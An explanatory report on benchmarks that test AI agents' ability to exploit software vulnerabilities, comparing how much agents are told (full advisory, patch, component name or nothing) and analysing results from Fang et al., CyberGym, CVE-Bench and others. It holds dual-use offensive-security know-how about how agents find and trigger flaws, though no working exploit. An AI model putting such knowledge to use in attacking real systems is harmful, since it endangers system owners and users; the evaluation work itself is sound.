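# What AI agents are told in vulnerability exploitation tests, from the full advisory to nothing

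## What is an agent told in a vulnerability exploitation test?

A vulnerability exploitation test measures whether an AI agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The testers run a copy of the flawed software in a closed environment where an attack can't hurt anyone. They give the agent tools and a goal, then check whether the attack worked. University groups built several of the best-known public tests, and AI developers now report results on some of them when they release new models.

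The testers also decide how much to tell the agent about the flaw before it starts. They may give it the full public description, only the code change that repaired the flaw, only the name of the faulty part, or nothing. This choice is called the test's information condition, and it can greatly affect the result. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) found that an agent built on GPT-4, now a very old model, exploited 87% of 15 vulnerabilities when given their descriptions and 7% when not.

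In this field, an agent is a language model that can use tools and react to what they return. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop of actions. The scaffold that Fang and colleagues wrote was 91 lines of code. The grader, which may be a script or a person reading logs, decides whether an attempt succeeded. Many scores are pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k can rise quickly with k, since an agent with a one-in-five chance on each independent attempt has a 67% chance of at least one success in five.

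### One vulnerability, from mistake to late patch

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker can use it to read data, change data or take the service down. The program runs the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, where each entry, called a CVE, has an identifier and a short description. A companion list, the CWE, sorts weaknesses by type.

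*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. It uses CVE-2024-4223, a flaw in the Tutor LMS plugin for the website software WordPress, as its worked example.

The plugin's developers wrote several functions that change data but left out the check on whether the person asking has permission. The code was open source, so outsiders could read it, but they had no particular reason to look at those functions. A flaw like this can go unnoticed for years. In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), agents being tested on old bugs happened to find nine unreported flaws that had been in the software for at least 969 days on average.

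A well-meaning person who finds the flaw usually tells the developer privately and keeps quiet while the developer works on a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives developers 90 days. Under Google Project Zero (2019), the team publishes its report 30 days after a fix reaches users, or at the deadline if no fix has arrived. Outsiders learned nothing in the meantime until July 2025, when Willis (2025) announced that the team would name the vendor, the product and the dates within about a week of each report. For example, an entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list, as of November 3, 2026, reads "Apple", "Image Codecs", with a report date of October 30 and a deadline of January 28, 2027. A reader learns roughly where to look but not what to look for. Willis argued that such a notice would not help attackers,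 because the team holds back anything that would materially assist discovery.

The patch, the code change that removes the flaw, comes next. In open-source projects the patch is often public before users have it. In *Mind the patch gap*, Ressler (2023) warned Chrome browser developers that attackers watch the code repository, work out the flaw from a new fix and attack users who don't have the update yet. This is called n-day exploitation. Google (2022) reported that it had cut Chrome's gap between fix and release from 35 days to an average of 18. Ressler also told developers not to bother disguising a fix with a vague commit message (the note that goes with a code change), since attackers will work around it. Zhu and colleagues used the patch for the Tutor LMS flaw to locate the faulty part when they built their own reference attack.

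The advisory is the public notice that describes the flaw, and even a "full" one can leave out a good deal. The CVE for Tutor LMS, published on May 16, 2024, names the plugin, the affected versions (everything up to 2.7.0) and the type of mistake (a missing permission check on "multiple functions"). It also gives the consequence, that people with no account can add, modify or delete data, but it does not name the functions. The CVE Program's rules allow this. A record must identify an affected product, give a type or cause, contain a prose description and link to at least one public reference, but it only has to specify modules or functions as far as needed to distinguish the vulnerability from others.

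An advisory sometimes comes out before the patch. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's list included six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix, and the team's policy is to make the details of such bugs public anyway.

In the last stage, some people have still not installed the update. A flaw that has been disclosed but is still open on some systems is called a one-day vulnerability. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a count showing that almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software, 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable. An attacker at this stage may have the advisory and the patch, and sometimes also a proof of concept (PoC), which is an input or script that shows the flaw can be triggered but does not necessarily do harm. An exploit goes further and uses the flaw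 to get something, such as protected data.

### The four information conditions

Each condition puts the agent roughly where an outsider stands at one of these stages.

| Condition | What the agent receives | What it must still work out | Who is in that position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-advisory | The published description of the vulnerability | The exact location, if the description omits it, and how to make the flaw do anything | An attacker after disclosure, facing systems without the update; a defender checking whether a known flaw affects their own systems |
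| Patch-only | The code change tied to the vulnerability, with no description | Which part of the change matters for security, what was wrong before it, and how to use that | An attacker watching a repository or comparing two releases; a defender judging how urgent an unexplained update is |
| Component-only | The name of the affected file, function or module | What is wrong with it, and everything after that | A reader of an early notice like Project Zero's; an auditor with one module to review |
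| Blind | The target and a goal | Everything, including where to look | An attacker hunting for new flaws; a security team checking its own product before release |

Real tests don't fit these rows exactly. Wang and colleagues built CyberGym, a set of 1,507 old vulnerabilities in open-source projects, with four levels of information, each including everything in the one before. Level 0 is blind because the agent gets only the code. Level 1 adds a description of the vulnerability, level 2 adds the chain of function calls that led to a crash, and level 3 adds the patch and the repaired code. Level 3 isn't patch-only, because the agent also has the description.

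Wang and colleagues produced the level 1 descriptions by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the developers' commit messages, rather than using the published advisories. They dropped cases in which the message did not say enough about the vulnerability's location and cause. The descriptions have a median length of only 24 words, but they probably point to the code more directly than a typical CVE description does. I would still count level 1 as full-advisory for most purposes.

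The component-only category covers an even wider range. "Image Codecs" may refer to a large body of code, while the name of a single function leaves the agent with perhaps a page to read.

### What the agent can inspect

Testers set the agent's information, which is what they tell it about the bug, separately from its access, which is what it can open, read or run.

In CyberGym, the agent has the source code and a program it can run. In CVE-Bench, it gets the address of a live web application, plus basic instructions if the application has no text interface, and has to learn the rest by sending requests. Wijayadi and colleagues give their agents two compiled versions of a program, one from before the fix and one from after, with the names and other debugging information removed. The agents can reverse-engineer and run both versions but never see the source. This report calls that patch-only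 information with access to binaries.

Two blind tests can therefore be quite different tasks. An agent given source code may have a lot to read, since the median CyberGym project has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines. But everything relevant is there, and the agent can try out ideas on its own copy of the program. An agent attacking a website sees only responses, so it has to guess how the site works. Zhu and colleagues list insufficient exploration among the common failures of their agents, which ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An agent that reads code well may be poor at probing a site, so neither task is simply a harder version of the other. Some reports do specify whether the agent had source code. *CyberEvolver* (2026), in a table of published CVE-Bench results, lists OpenAI's run with GPT-5.3-Codex as both zero-day and without source code.

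An agent with open web access can also find an advisory that the tester withheld, and it is hard to be sure that it hasn't. The agent that Fang and colleagues built could search the web, where CVE descriptions are easy to find. Wijayadi and colleagues turned web search off and allowed outgoing traffic only to a short list of approved services.

### Why "zero-day setting" is a loose name

Many papers call the blind condition the zero-day setting. The term usually has a stricter meaning, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *zero day attack* as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. The vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench were all in a public database before the tests ran. Zhu and colleagues simulated a zero-day by leaving the description out of the prompt.

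One reason this matters is that the model may remember the bug. *PatchBench* (2026) raises this concern about repair, because Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in an older benchmark of public vulnerabilities and may have been reproducing fixes from memory. The same could happen with attacks, but Wang and colleagues tested four models from 2025 and found no significant difference between bugs from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

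The other reason, which gets less attention, is that the bug in a benchmark task has already been found, and the testers have confirmed that it can be triggered or exploited. The agent is therefore certain to be searching software that contains a bug. Anyone hunting for zero-days outside a benchmark has no such guarantee, and may spend weeks on software with no usable bug.

CyberGym includes both situations. Besides testing agents on old bugs, Wang and colleagues gave agents the code for the current versions of 431 projects, again with no description, and confirmed 25 flaws that nobody had reported. Those were true zero-days, but the agents' instructions were much the same as for the old bugs.

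The term "one-day" is also used inconsistently. Fang et al. and Zhu et al. use it for an agent given the CVE description, Wijayadi et al. for an agent given a patched program but no description, and Wang et al. for an agent given the description, the crash trace and the patch. Checking what was in the prompt is safer than relying on the label.

### Five steps from flaw to attack

To see what each condition spares the agent, it helps to split the work up:

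1. Finding: picking out the part of the software that contains the flaw.
2. Understanding: working out what is wrong there and under what circumstances it matters.
3. Reaching: getting the program to run the faulty code at all.
4. Triggering: making the flaw take effect.
5. Achieving a goal: using the effect to read protected data, change records or take control.

In Tutor LMS, the agent finds the vulnerability by noticing which functions lack the permission check, and understands it by working out what they would let someone without permission do. Reaching the flaw and triggering it are nearly the same step, because a request to such a function from someone without permission is enough to trigger it. The goal might be to change the database, which the CVE-Bench grader detects by comparing a table before and after the attack.

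These steps are more distinct for memory errors, the kind of flaw in CyberGym. In one task, the description identified the vulnerable function in an image reader and explained that a block of data shorter than the code expects triggers the flaw. This covered finding the flaw and most of understanding it, but the agent still had to learn the file format and build an image valid enough for the program to read as far as the bad block. Reaching the flaw can be the hard part. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only about 10% of the time on tasks where the known PoC was longer than 100 bytes, which usually means a more complicated input format.

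An advisory helps mostly with the first two steps. A patch shows where the developers changed the code, but the agent has to work out why, and a component name only narrows the search. With any of these, the agent still has to work out the last three steps itself, although a crash trace like the one in CyberGym's level 2 shows part of the route to the flaw.

Graders also differ in what they require the agent to achieve. CyberGym's requires only that the agent trigger the flaw, with an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. CVE-Bench's requires the agent to achieve any one of eight goals. Wijayadi and colleagues score both triggering the flaw and achieving a goal on the same 100 tasks, where the goal is to read a secret file on the target machine. Codex with GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 88% of the tasks and achieved the goal in 20%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 triggered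 it in 85% but achieved the goal in 6%, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 triggered it in 64% but never achieved the goal.

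## What happened in 2024 when the CVE descriptions were withheld?

In April 2024, Fang and colleagues reported that their agent exploited 13 of 15 vulnerabilities (87%) when given the full advisory and one (7%) when the CVE description was withheld. They concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. The other figures in their paper support this only in part, because the agent found some of the bugs without the description but failed to exploit most of those.

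GPT-4's scores are now out of date. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 tasks in *ExploitGym*, and according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, the frontier models of 2026 can both find flaws in real code and exploit them. The experiment's design is still useful because Fang and colleagues changed what the agent knew while keeping the model, the tools and the bugs the same.

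### Fifteen bugs and a 91-line agent

Fang and colleagues took 14 of the 15 vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue, two of which share a CVE number. The other, ACIDRain, came from a 2017 academic paper. It is a timing flaw in how web shops handle overlapping database requests, and thieves used a form of it in a $50 million attack on a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the vulnerabilities are in web applications, but others are in a Python package and a program for managing containers, the sealed-off environments in which companies run software. Eight had a severity rating of high or critical.

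The choice of vulnerabilities probably raised the full-advisory score. The team could only use open-source software that they could rebuild in a closed environment, and they dropped some candidates because the CVE descriptions said too little. The remaining bugs therefore have better public descriptions than average.

The scaffold ran a simple loop of actions called ReAct and gave the agent a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. In a prompt of 1,056 tokens (words or parts of words), the team urged the agent to be creative, not give up and try different approaches. The agent had no separate planner and couldn't hand work to other agents. The team left the prompt out of the paper at OpenAI's request but offered it to people who asked.

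Fang and colleagues judged by hand whether each attempt succeeded, and they don't give a written criterion. The 87% is a pass@5 score. Only 40% of the agent's individual attempts with the descriptions worked, which comes to 30 of 75, with five attempts on each of 15 bugs.

The 87% headline figure therefore depends heavily on allowing five attempts. If every attempt had the same 40% chance of success, five attempts would solve 92% of the bugs at least once, which is close to the actual result. The 87% may matter most to someone who can keep trying, but 40% is the better number for someone who gets one try before the target's owner notices.

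The agent never exploited two of the bugs. One was in Iris, a tool for teams that respond to security incidents, where the agent couldn't get the menus to work and kept trying to use forms it hadn't opened. The other was in Hertzbeat. The detailed description of that bug was in Chinese while the prompt was in English, which Fang and colleagues suggest may have confused the agent.

The team also tested GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models with the descriptions, and none exploited any of the bugs. Neither did ZAP or Metasploit, two widely used security tools, although the team couldn't run them on several of the bugs. Because all of these scored zero, the team tested only GPT-4 without the descriptions.

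### How much can 15 bugs show?

The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion based on few cases, runs from about 62% to 96% for 13 out of 15 and from about 1% to 30% for one out of 15. One more success would have doubled the 7% rate, so it is only a rough measure of what GPT-4 could do without the CVE descriptions in 2024.

The evidence for the drop itself is much stronger. The two ranges don't overlap, and the same bugs appear in both conditions, so they can be compared one by one. At least 12 bugs went from solved to unsolved when the team removed the description, and at most one went the other way. If descriptions made no difference, a split that lopsided would come up less than once in 500 tries.

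These calculations account only for chance, not for how the team picked the bugs. A set of 15 obscure or difficult bugs might have given quite different success rates, both with the CVE descriptions and without them.

Fang and colleagues don't report the success rate per attempt when the descriptions were withheld, but it was between 1% and 7%, down from 40% with the descriptions. The agent exploited only one bug, and it had five attempts at each, so it succeeded in one to five of 75 attempts.

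### The agent found five bugs and exploited one

To see what had gone wrong, Fang and colleagues counted how many vulnerabilities the agent without CVE descriptions had correctly identified in at least one of its five attempts. It identified five of the 15 (33.3%) and exploited one of those five.

Suppose the description only helps with finding the bug. Once the blind agent has found one, it should then do as well as an agent that had the description all along, and exploit about 13 in every 15. The expected blind score is

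5/15 × 13/15 = 65/225 ≈ 29%

or a little over four bugs, where the agent managed one. Bad luck is a poor explanation. With a 13-in-15 chance on each of five bugs, one success or none would happen about once in 700 tries. Even if the true chance was only 62%, the bottom of the Wilson interval, it would happen about once in 14.

Some of the gap may come from how the calculation treats repeated attempts. Both fractions are pass@5 figures, so multiplying them assumes that the agent had five tries at exploiting every bug it identified. But a bug counts as identified even if the agent identified it in only one of five attempts, which would give it only one chance to exploit that bug. If that happened with every identified bug, the calculation should use the agent's success rate per attempt when given the description, which was 40%. That gives 5/15 × 40% = 13%, or two bugs, and one success would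 be unsurprising when two are expected. Fang and colleagues don't say in how many attempts the agent identified each bug, so a reasonable expectation lies anywhere from 13% to 29%.

If it's near the top of that range, a lot is still unexplained. One likely factor is that a description keeps helping after the agent has found the bug. An agent may suspect a certain type of flaw on a site but not know which page or input to use, and a good description often includes those details.

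A description also lets the agent know that the flaw exists. With ACIDRain, for example, Fang and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from outside whether a site has the flaw. The attack takes several steps, including placing a test order and writing a program. If an attempt fails, an agent that knows the flaw is there should fix its program and try again, but an agent that only suspects the flaw can't tell whether the program or the suspicion was wrong.

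The paper also doesn't define "identified." It could mean naming the right type of flaw, which is much easier than locating a particular one. Five of the 15 bugs involve cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in other visitors' browsers. An agent that guessed cross-site scripting every time would have named the right type for 33% of the set without learning anything about the sites. There is no evidence that GPT-4 did this, but if the graders were generous about what counted, the agent may have found fewer than five bugs and exploited a larger share of the ones it found.

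The agent took an average of 24.3 actions per run with the description and 21.3 without it, even though without it the agent also had to find the vulnerability. Fang and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Web pages and terminal logs fill the window quickly, and an average run with the description used 347,000 tokens. One successful attack with the description took 100 actions, 70 of them just to get around a WordPress site, so a run that ended after about 21 actions would not have completed it.

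The agent also used its actions poorly. On a bug in flusity-CMS, a program for building websites, the agent without the description began by listing several types of attack that might work. In cases like this, it typically picked one type, tried variations on it and never went back to the others, even though the prompt told it to try different approaches. A description would have prevented this mistake by naming the type of attack, and so would a scaffold that made the agent try another type.

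Fang and colleagues also report that, without the descriptions, the agent found 55.6% of the bugs published after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff of November 2023. They count 11 such bugs, but no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%, while five out of nine does. The agent exploited nine post-cutoff bugs when it had the descriptions, so the most likely explanation is that they used those nine as the base.

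If so, all five bugs that the agent identified were newer than its training data, and it identified none of the four older ones. This would count against the idea that it was remembering old advisories, though four bugs is a very small sample. The agent would also have exploited all five of the newer bugs with the description but only one without it, so the drop after identification would be a little steeper than the 29% calculation implies.

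### Rohlf's objection to the 87%

Ten days after the paper came out, the security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed what the agent's success with the descriptions showed. *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) reported that he had found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long. The US National Vulnerability Database linked to them from its entry for each CVE, and that entry was often the first search result. The agent could search the web, and Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had probably been fetching other people's exploits and fitting them together. He considered this a useful kind of automation but not evidence of a new hacking ability.

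He tried a stricter version himself, giving GPT-4 only a CVE description. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a technical detail that the public proofs of concept contained. He also complained that nobody could settle the matter because Fang and colleagues had released neither their code nor the agent's output. He had already disputed an earlier paper from the same group in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. Shanchieh Yang, a research director at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Gregory (2024) that the 87% might be an overstatement and asked for the code and more details.

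If Rohlf is right, the agent in the 2024 experiment's full-advisory condition would have had the description and the CVE number, and could often have found a working exploit with a single search. Withholding the description would have removed the easiest way to find the rest of the public record on the bug. The fall from 87% to 7% would then reflect the value of that whole record, and the value of the description alone might be a good deal smaller. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, a news report on the paper, likewise says that the agent needed the complete description plus further information from embedded links.

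Rohlf showed that the exploits were available, but not that the agent used them. The agent exploited 13 bugs and he found public exploits for 11, so at least two of its successes were on bugs for which he had found none. One was ACIDRain, which has no CVE entry, although the 2017 paper had described the attack. His own test is also weak evidence, because he mentions one failure and doesn't say whether GPT-4 could use tools or try things out on a running copy of the software, as the agent in the experiment could. An agent with a running copy can sometimes discover a detail that the description omits.

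The success rate of 40% per attempt is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of his account. If the agent had a short, working exploit most of the time, it should have succeeded more often. Perhaps it fetched the exploits in only some runs, or fetched them but couldn't adapt them. The team did not publish the logs, which would show what happened.

Fang and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Rohlf directly. In their next paper, they said they had checked by hand that the agents did not look up the vulnerabilities, through search engines or otherwise. That check would answer his main complaint for the new experiment, but not for the April one.

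### A team of agents in place of one

The group's next paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), addressed the agent's habit of getting stuck on one type of attack. The group released a first version in June 2024 and published a revised one at a conference in March 2026. In the revised version, they split the work among several GPT-4 agents. A planner explores the website and decides what to try and where. A manager then chooses from six agents. Four specialise in one type of attack each, one runs the ZAP scanner, and one is a generalist. The manager reads the results of earlier runs and can send the same agent back with better instructions or switch to a different one.

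The team of agents had to find 14 web vulnerabilities, all published after the model's knowledge cutoff. None of the agents received a CVE description, but each had some general reading material on its speciality, and the prompts included practical details such as a user account for the site. As in April, the researchers checked the results by hand.

The team of agents exploited 42% of the bugs at pass@5, which must be six of the 14, and 18% of its individual attempts succeeded. Zhu and colleagues also ran the single agent from April on these bugs, with and without the descriptions, but they chart its results and give only ratios in the text. At pass@5, the team did 2.0 times as well as the single agent without descriptions, and the single agent with descriptions did about 1.8 times as well as the team. The single agent therefore exploited about 76% of the bugs with the descriptions and 21%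 without, which is closest to 11 and three of the 14.

| Experiment | Agent | What it received | Solved at pass@5 | Success per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024, 15 bugs | Single | Description | 13 (87%) | 40% |
| April 2024, 15 bugs | Single | Nothing about the bug | 1 (7%) | 1% to 7% (inferred) |
| Follow-up, 14 bugs | Single | Description and vulnerable addresses | about 11 (inferred) | Not stated |
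| Follow-up, 14 bugs | Single | Nothing about the bug | about 3 (inferred) | about 4% (inferred) |
| Follow-up, 14 bugs | Team | Nothing about the bug | 6 (42%) | 18% |

Withholding the descriptions lowered the single agent's score by about 55 percentage points in the follow-up, compared with 80 in April. Its score with the descriptions was between three and four times its score without them, compared with 13 times in April. The smaller gap is a bit surprising, because in the follow-up the agent given the descriptions also received the vulnerable endpoints, the specific web addresses where the flaw sits, which should have widened the gap.

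Most of the difference between the two papers could be noise. The Wilson interval for three out of 14 is about 8% to 48%, which overlaps a good deal with the interval for one out of 15. The two sets of bugs also have only four CVEs in common. In the follow-up, Zhu and colleagues used only web vulnerabilities with a clear test for success, which may have suited the agent. The drop from 87% to 7% is one measurement, and the same group got a quite different result when it measured the effect again.

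In ablations, the researchers removed one part of the team at a time, which gives some idea of where the improvement came from. Replacing the specialists with a single generic agent halved the pass@5 score to about three bugs, no better than the original single agent. Taking away the reading material cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of 2.1. Zhu and colleagues put the loss at pass@5 at 20%, but don't make clear whether that means a fifth of the score or 20 percentage points.

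Calling the specialists at random, with no planner or manager, hurt performance most. The score at pass@5 fell by a factor of six, to about one bug out of 14, and successes per attempt fell by a factor of 13, which is worse than a single agent. Specialists apparently help little without another agent to direct them. MetaGPT, a general-purpose multi-agent system that wasn't built for hacking, solved none of the bugs.

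A stronger model didn't help either. Zhu and colleagues put o3, a reasoning model from 2025, into the same team, and it exploited five of the 14 bugs (36%) at pass@5. That was one fewer than GPT-4, which is no real difference. In the logs, they found that o3 had copied commands from the documents in 30% of its attempts without adapting them to the target website, which led to repeated "404 Not Found" errors. They had written the scaffold and the documents with GPT-4 in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how o3 would have done with a setup of its own.

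The paper's results differ between versions, and the later figures are safer to cite. In the June 2024 version, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), under the same title, reported 53% at pass@5 and 33% per attempt on a stated 15 vulnerabilities, although their tables list 14. By 2026 the researchers had replaced two of the listed bugs and given the specialist in database attacks an extra tool. The success rate per attempt nearly halved, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain why. The single agent's results hardly changed, since the ratios in the June version imply about 11 bugs with descriptions and three without, the same counts as in 2026.

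### What the team could and couldn't make up for

The team that scored 42% had a better scaffold than the single agent that scored 76%, as well as less information, so comparing the two scores doesn't show that better organisation closed a good part of the gap left by the missing descriptions. Zhu and colleagues encourage that reading by calling the single agent with descriptions an upper bound on performance, but it isn't really one. Nobody ran the team with the descriptions. It might have exploited all 14 bugs that way, in which case the gap between conditions would be about as wide as before. Measuring how much a description helps requires holding the scaffold fixed, as both papers do with the single agent.

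The follow-up shows that an agent's score without the CVE description depends heavily on the scaffold. When both used GPT-4 and neither had the description, the team of agents solved about twice as many bugs as the single agent and succeeded 4.3 times as often per attempt. In April, the single agent missed some bugs because it stopped looking, not because it was unable to find them.

The April agent, working alone, got stuck on the flusity-CMS bug, but the team in the follow-up exploited it by changing its approach, which the single agent hadn't managed to do. The manager first sent the cross-site scripting specialist, which ran three times. The first run ended with a list of ideas, the second with a flaw other than the one in the CVE, and the third with another flaw that was on the benchmark's list. The manager then sent the database specialist, which failed three times. The earlier runs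 had shown that the administration page was the interesting part of the site, so the manager sent a third specialist there, and it exploited the bug on its first run.

Each run of the agent team cost $4.39 on average at GPT-4's prices. Only 18% of runs succeeded, so each successful exploit cost about $24. In April, when the agent had descriptions, a run cost $3.52 and a successful exploit cost $8.80. The researchers roughly estimated that a human expert would take half an hour with a description and an hour and a half without one, a similar increase. The two tests used different sets of bugs, so the comparison is loose, but having the description evidently cut the cost of an exploit by about two thirds.

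More attempts would probably not have helped the team solve many more bugs. With an 18% chance of solving any given bug on each attempt, the team would have solved about 63% of them in five attempts. It solved 43%, so its successes were concentrated on a few bugs, and it failed every attempt on the other eight. Zhu and colleagues describe two of those eight, both of which depended on a web address that was hard to find by browsing the site.

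One of these was in alf.io, a ticket reservation system, and it too appears in both papers. In April, the single agent exploited it when given the description, taking an average of about 35 actions per run. The team, which had a planner and specialists but no description, never exploited it. The team needed an address that wasn't mentioned on the website or in the software's public documentation.

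## What does a test with the full advisory measure, and how much does each detail help?

An agent with a full advisory has little left to search for, so its score mostly reflects how well it can understand, reach and trigger the flaw. Those steps can still be very hard. In 2025, GPT-4.1 failed on 83% of the bugs in CyberGym even when it had a description of the bug, a crash trace and the patch.

The difficulty depends partly on the advisory, and tests differ a lot in what they give the agent under that name.

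### From a bare identifier to step-by-step instructions

The shortest version is a CVE number alone. In *ReproBench*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the identifiers of 30 vulnerabilities in firmware, the software built into devices such as routers, and asked them to reproduce each one. The agents could use the web, and the team had picked vulnerabilities with plenty of public material, such as advisories, blog posts and PoCs. An identifier contains very little information, but an agent with web access can use it to find nearly everything published about the bug.

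The agents did not get the software, though. They had to find the right firmware online, unpack it, pick out the vulnerable program and get it running outside the device before they could attack it. He and colleagues tested five models, for a total of 150 pairings of a model with a bug, and allowed three tries per pairing. Most of the failures came during setup, as the agent got the real program running in only 11 pairings. In eight of those it also triggered the vulnerability, for a score of 5.3%.

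The eight successes involve only five of the 30 bugs. Three of the eight were on the same bug, in a device with the same type of processor as the test machine, so the agents could run its software without an emulator. On another test machine, that bug might have been as hard to exploit as the rest. In 45.3% of all runs, the agent wrote an imitation of the vulnerable program and attacked that instead. The grader gave no credit for this, but a grader that only checked for a crash could have passed many of those runs.

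CyberGym gives the agent the software and a description of the bug. Wang and colleagues took its 1,507 bugs, from 188 projects written largely in C and C++, from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to open-source programs and keeps the inputs that cause crashes. The descriptions are only about a sentence long, and some help more than others. One names a module that doesn't properly check the length of some data and gives the type of memory error that results, but the agent still has to find the right place in the module. The description for the image reader mentioned earlier names the exact function.

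*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has the longest advisories. It uses 40 bug bounties, which are rewards that organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws, from 25 software systems. A bounty report has a title, details of the vulnerability and steps to reproduce it. The report on Lunary, a platform for AI developers, describes how one user can delete another organisation's project. It gives the file, line numbers and version, then goes through the attack from one account to the other. An agent with this report knows where the flaw is and roughly what to do, although Zhang and colleagues warn that bounty reports are often unclear and leave out steps.

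| Test | What the agent receives about the bug | What it can work with | Best agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReproBench | A CVE identifier | The web, but no copy of the software | 17% within three tries (GLM-5.2, 30 bugs) |
| CyberGym, level 1 | A description, median 24 words | Source code and a program that runs its inputs | 22% (GPT-5 with high reasoning, 300 bugs) |
| BountyBench, Exploit task | The whole bounty report and a script that checks for success | Source code and, where relevant, a running system | 67.5% within three tries (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 40 bugs) |

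The scores rise with the length of the advisory, but these tests differ in so many other ways that the rise means very little. GLM-5.2, the newest of the three models, has the lowest score. CyberGym and BountyBench are more useful here because each also tests the same agents on the same bugs with different amounts of information.

### What is left to do after reading the advisory

The clearest evidence that agents given a description have little searching left to do comes from small models that can run on one graphics card. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran 12 configurations of Alibaba's Qwen models on ten CyberGym bugs, three times each, with the code and the description. In almost every run they examined, including failed ones, the agent named the vulnerable function and had the right idea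 of what was wrong. Runs succeeded when the agent turned that idea into a working input.

A description may already contain the function's name, as it does for the image reader, one of the ten bugs, so naming the function is less impressive than it sounds. This strengthens the point that a full-advisory score reflects little searching.

Of the 360 runs, 211 succeeded (59%). The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 14 of its 30 runs, and the four best configurations succeeded in 21 each. All 12 configurations solved most of the six easier bugs, so only the other four bugs separated strong models from weak ones. The 59% success rate doesn't apply to all of CyberGym, because the ten bugs were specially selected and mix bugs that leading agents usually solve with bugs they rarely solve.

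BountyBench also had agents repair each flaw after receiving details of it. An agent that repairs a flaw properly has almost certainly found and understood it. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repaired 35 of the 40 flaws but exploited only 23. OpenAI's Codex, running o4-mini, repaired 36 and exploited 13. Both agents evidently understood many flaws that they couldn't or wouldn't exploit. Codex with o4-mini refused to cooperate 11.2% of the time on safety grounds, which explains some of the gap between its repairs and its exploits.

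The five agents that Zhang and colleagues built themselves show a smaller gap or none between repairing and exploiting bugs, partly because some of their repairs broke other parts of the software. Their GPT-4.1 agent blocked the attack on 34 bugs, but 14 of those repairs failed tests of whether the software still worked. It exploited only 22, so it too had probably located more of the flaws than it could exploit.

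Even with full instructions, an agent can still have real work to do. In one task, on the machine-learning tool MLflow, the attack described in the report began by creating a large number of records. The agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried this and found that its account only had permission to view. It then succeeded with a version of the attack that didn't need new records. The agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same report, wrote a similar first script but submitted it without testing it and failed.

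With memory errors, the main obstacle seems to be building the input. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 solved 43.5% of the CyberGym bugs with a known PoC under 10 bytes and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55.3%, compared with the roughly 10% mentioned earlier for PoCs over 100 bytes. Nothing obvious would make the descriptions worse for bugs with long inputs, so the drop probably comes from the difficulty of reaching the flaw. Length is only a rough guide to that difficulty, since a randomly generated input may be longer than necessary.

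A pass-or-fail score doesn't show which of these obstacles stopped an agent, but a few tests now grade the stages separately. ReproBench awards points for six stages. According to Epoch AI, ExploitBench tests agents on 41 already-patched bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and grades them on a scale from reaching the vulnerable code to taking full control of the program.

### CyberGym's four levels

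CyberGym tests how much each detail helps on a large scale. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 at all four levels with the same scaffold, OpenHands, and the same grader. The agent could take up to 100 steps on each bug, submitting inputs and seeing what they did.

| Level | What the agent receives | Bugs solved | Approximate count out of 1,507 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The code | 3.5% | 53 | 2.7% to 4.6% |
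| 1 | The code and the description | 9.4% | 141 | 8.0% to 10.9% |
| 2 | All of that and the crash trace | 13.1% | 197 | 11.5% to 14.9% |
| 3 | All of that, the patch and the repaired code | 17.1% | 258 | 15.3% to 19.1% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, calculated from the counts. None of them overlap, so each addition almost certainly helped. The description helped most, adding 5.9 percentage points and multiplying the score by 2.7. The crash trace added 3.7 points and the patch added 4.0.

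These gains depend on the order in which the details are added. The crash trace often repeats a location already in the description. An agent that got the trace first might have gained more from it and less from the description. For the same reason, the four-point gain at level 3 doesn't show what an agent could do with the patch alone.

The improvement from level 0 to level 1 probably overstates how much the description helps the agent understand the bug. The agent must trigger one particular bug at both levels, but it knows which one only at level 1. If it crashes the program through a different flaw at level 0, it gets no credit.

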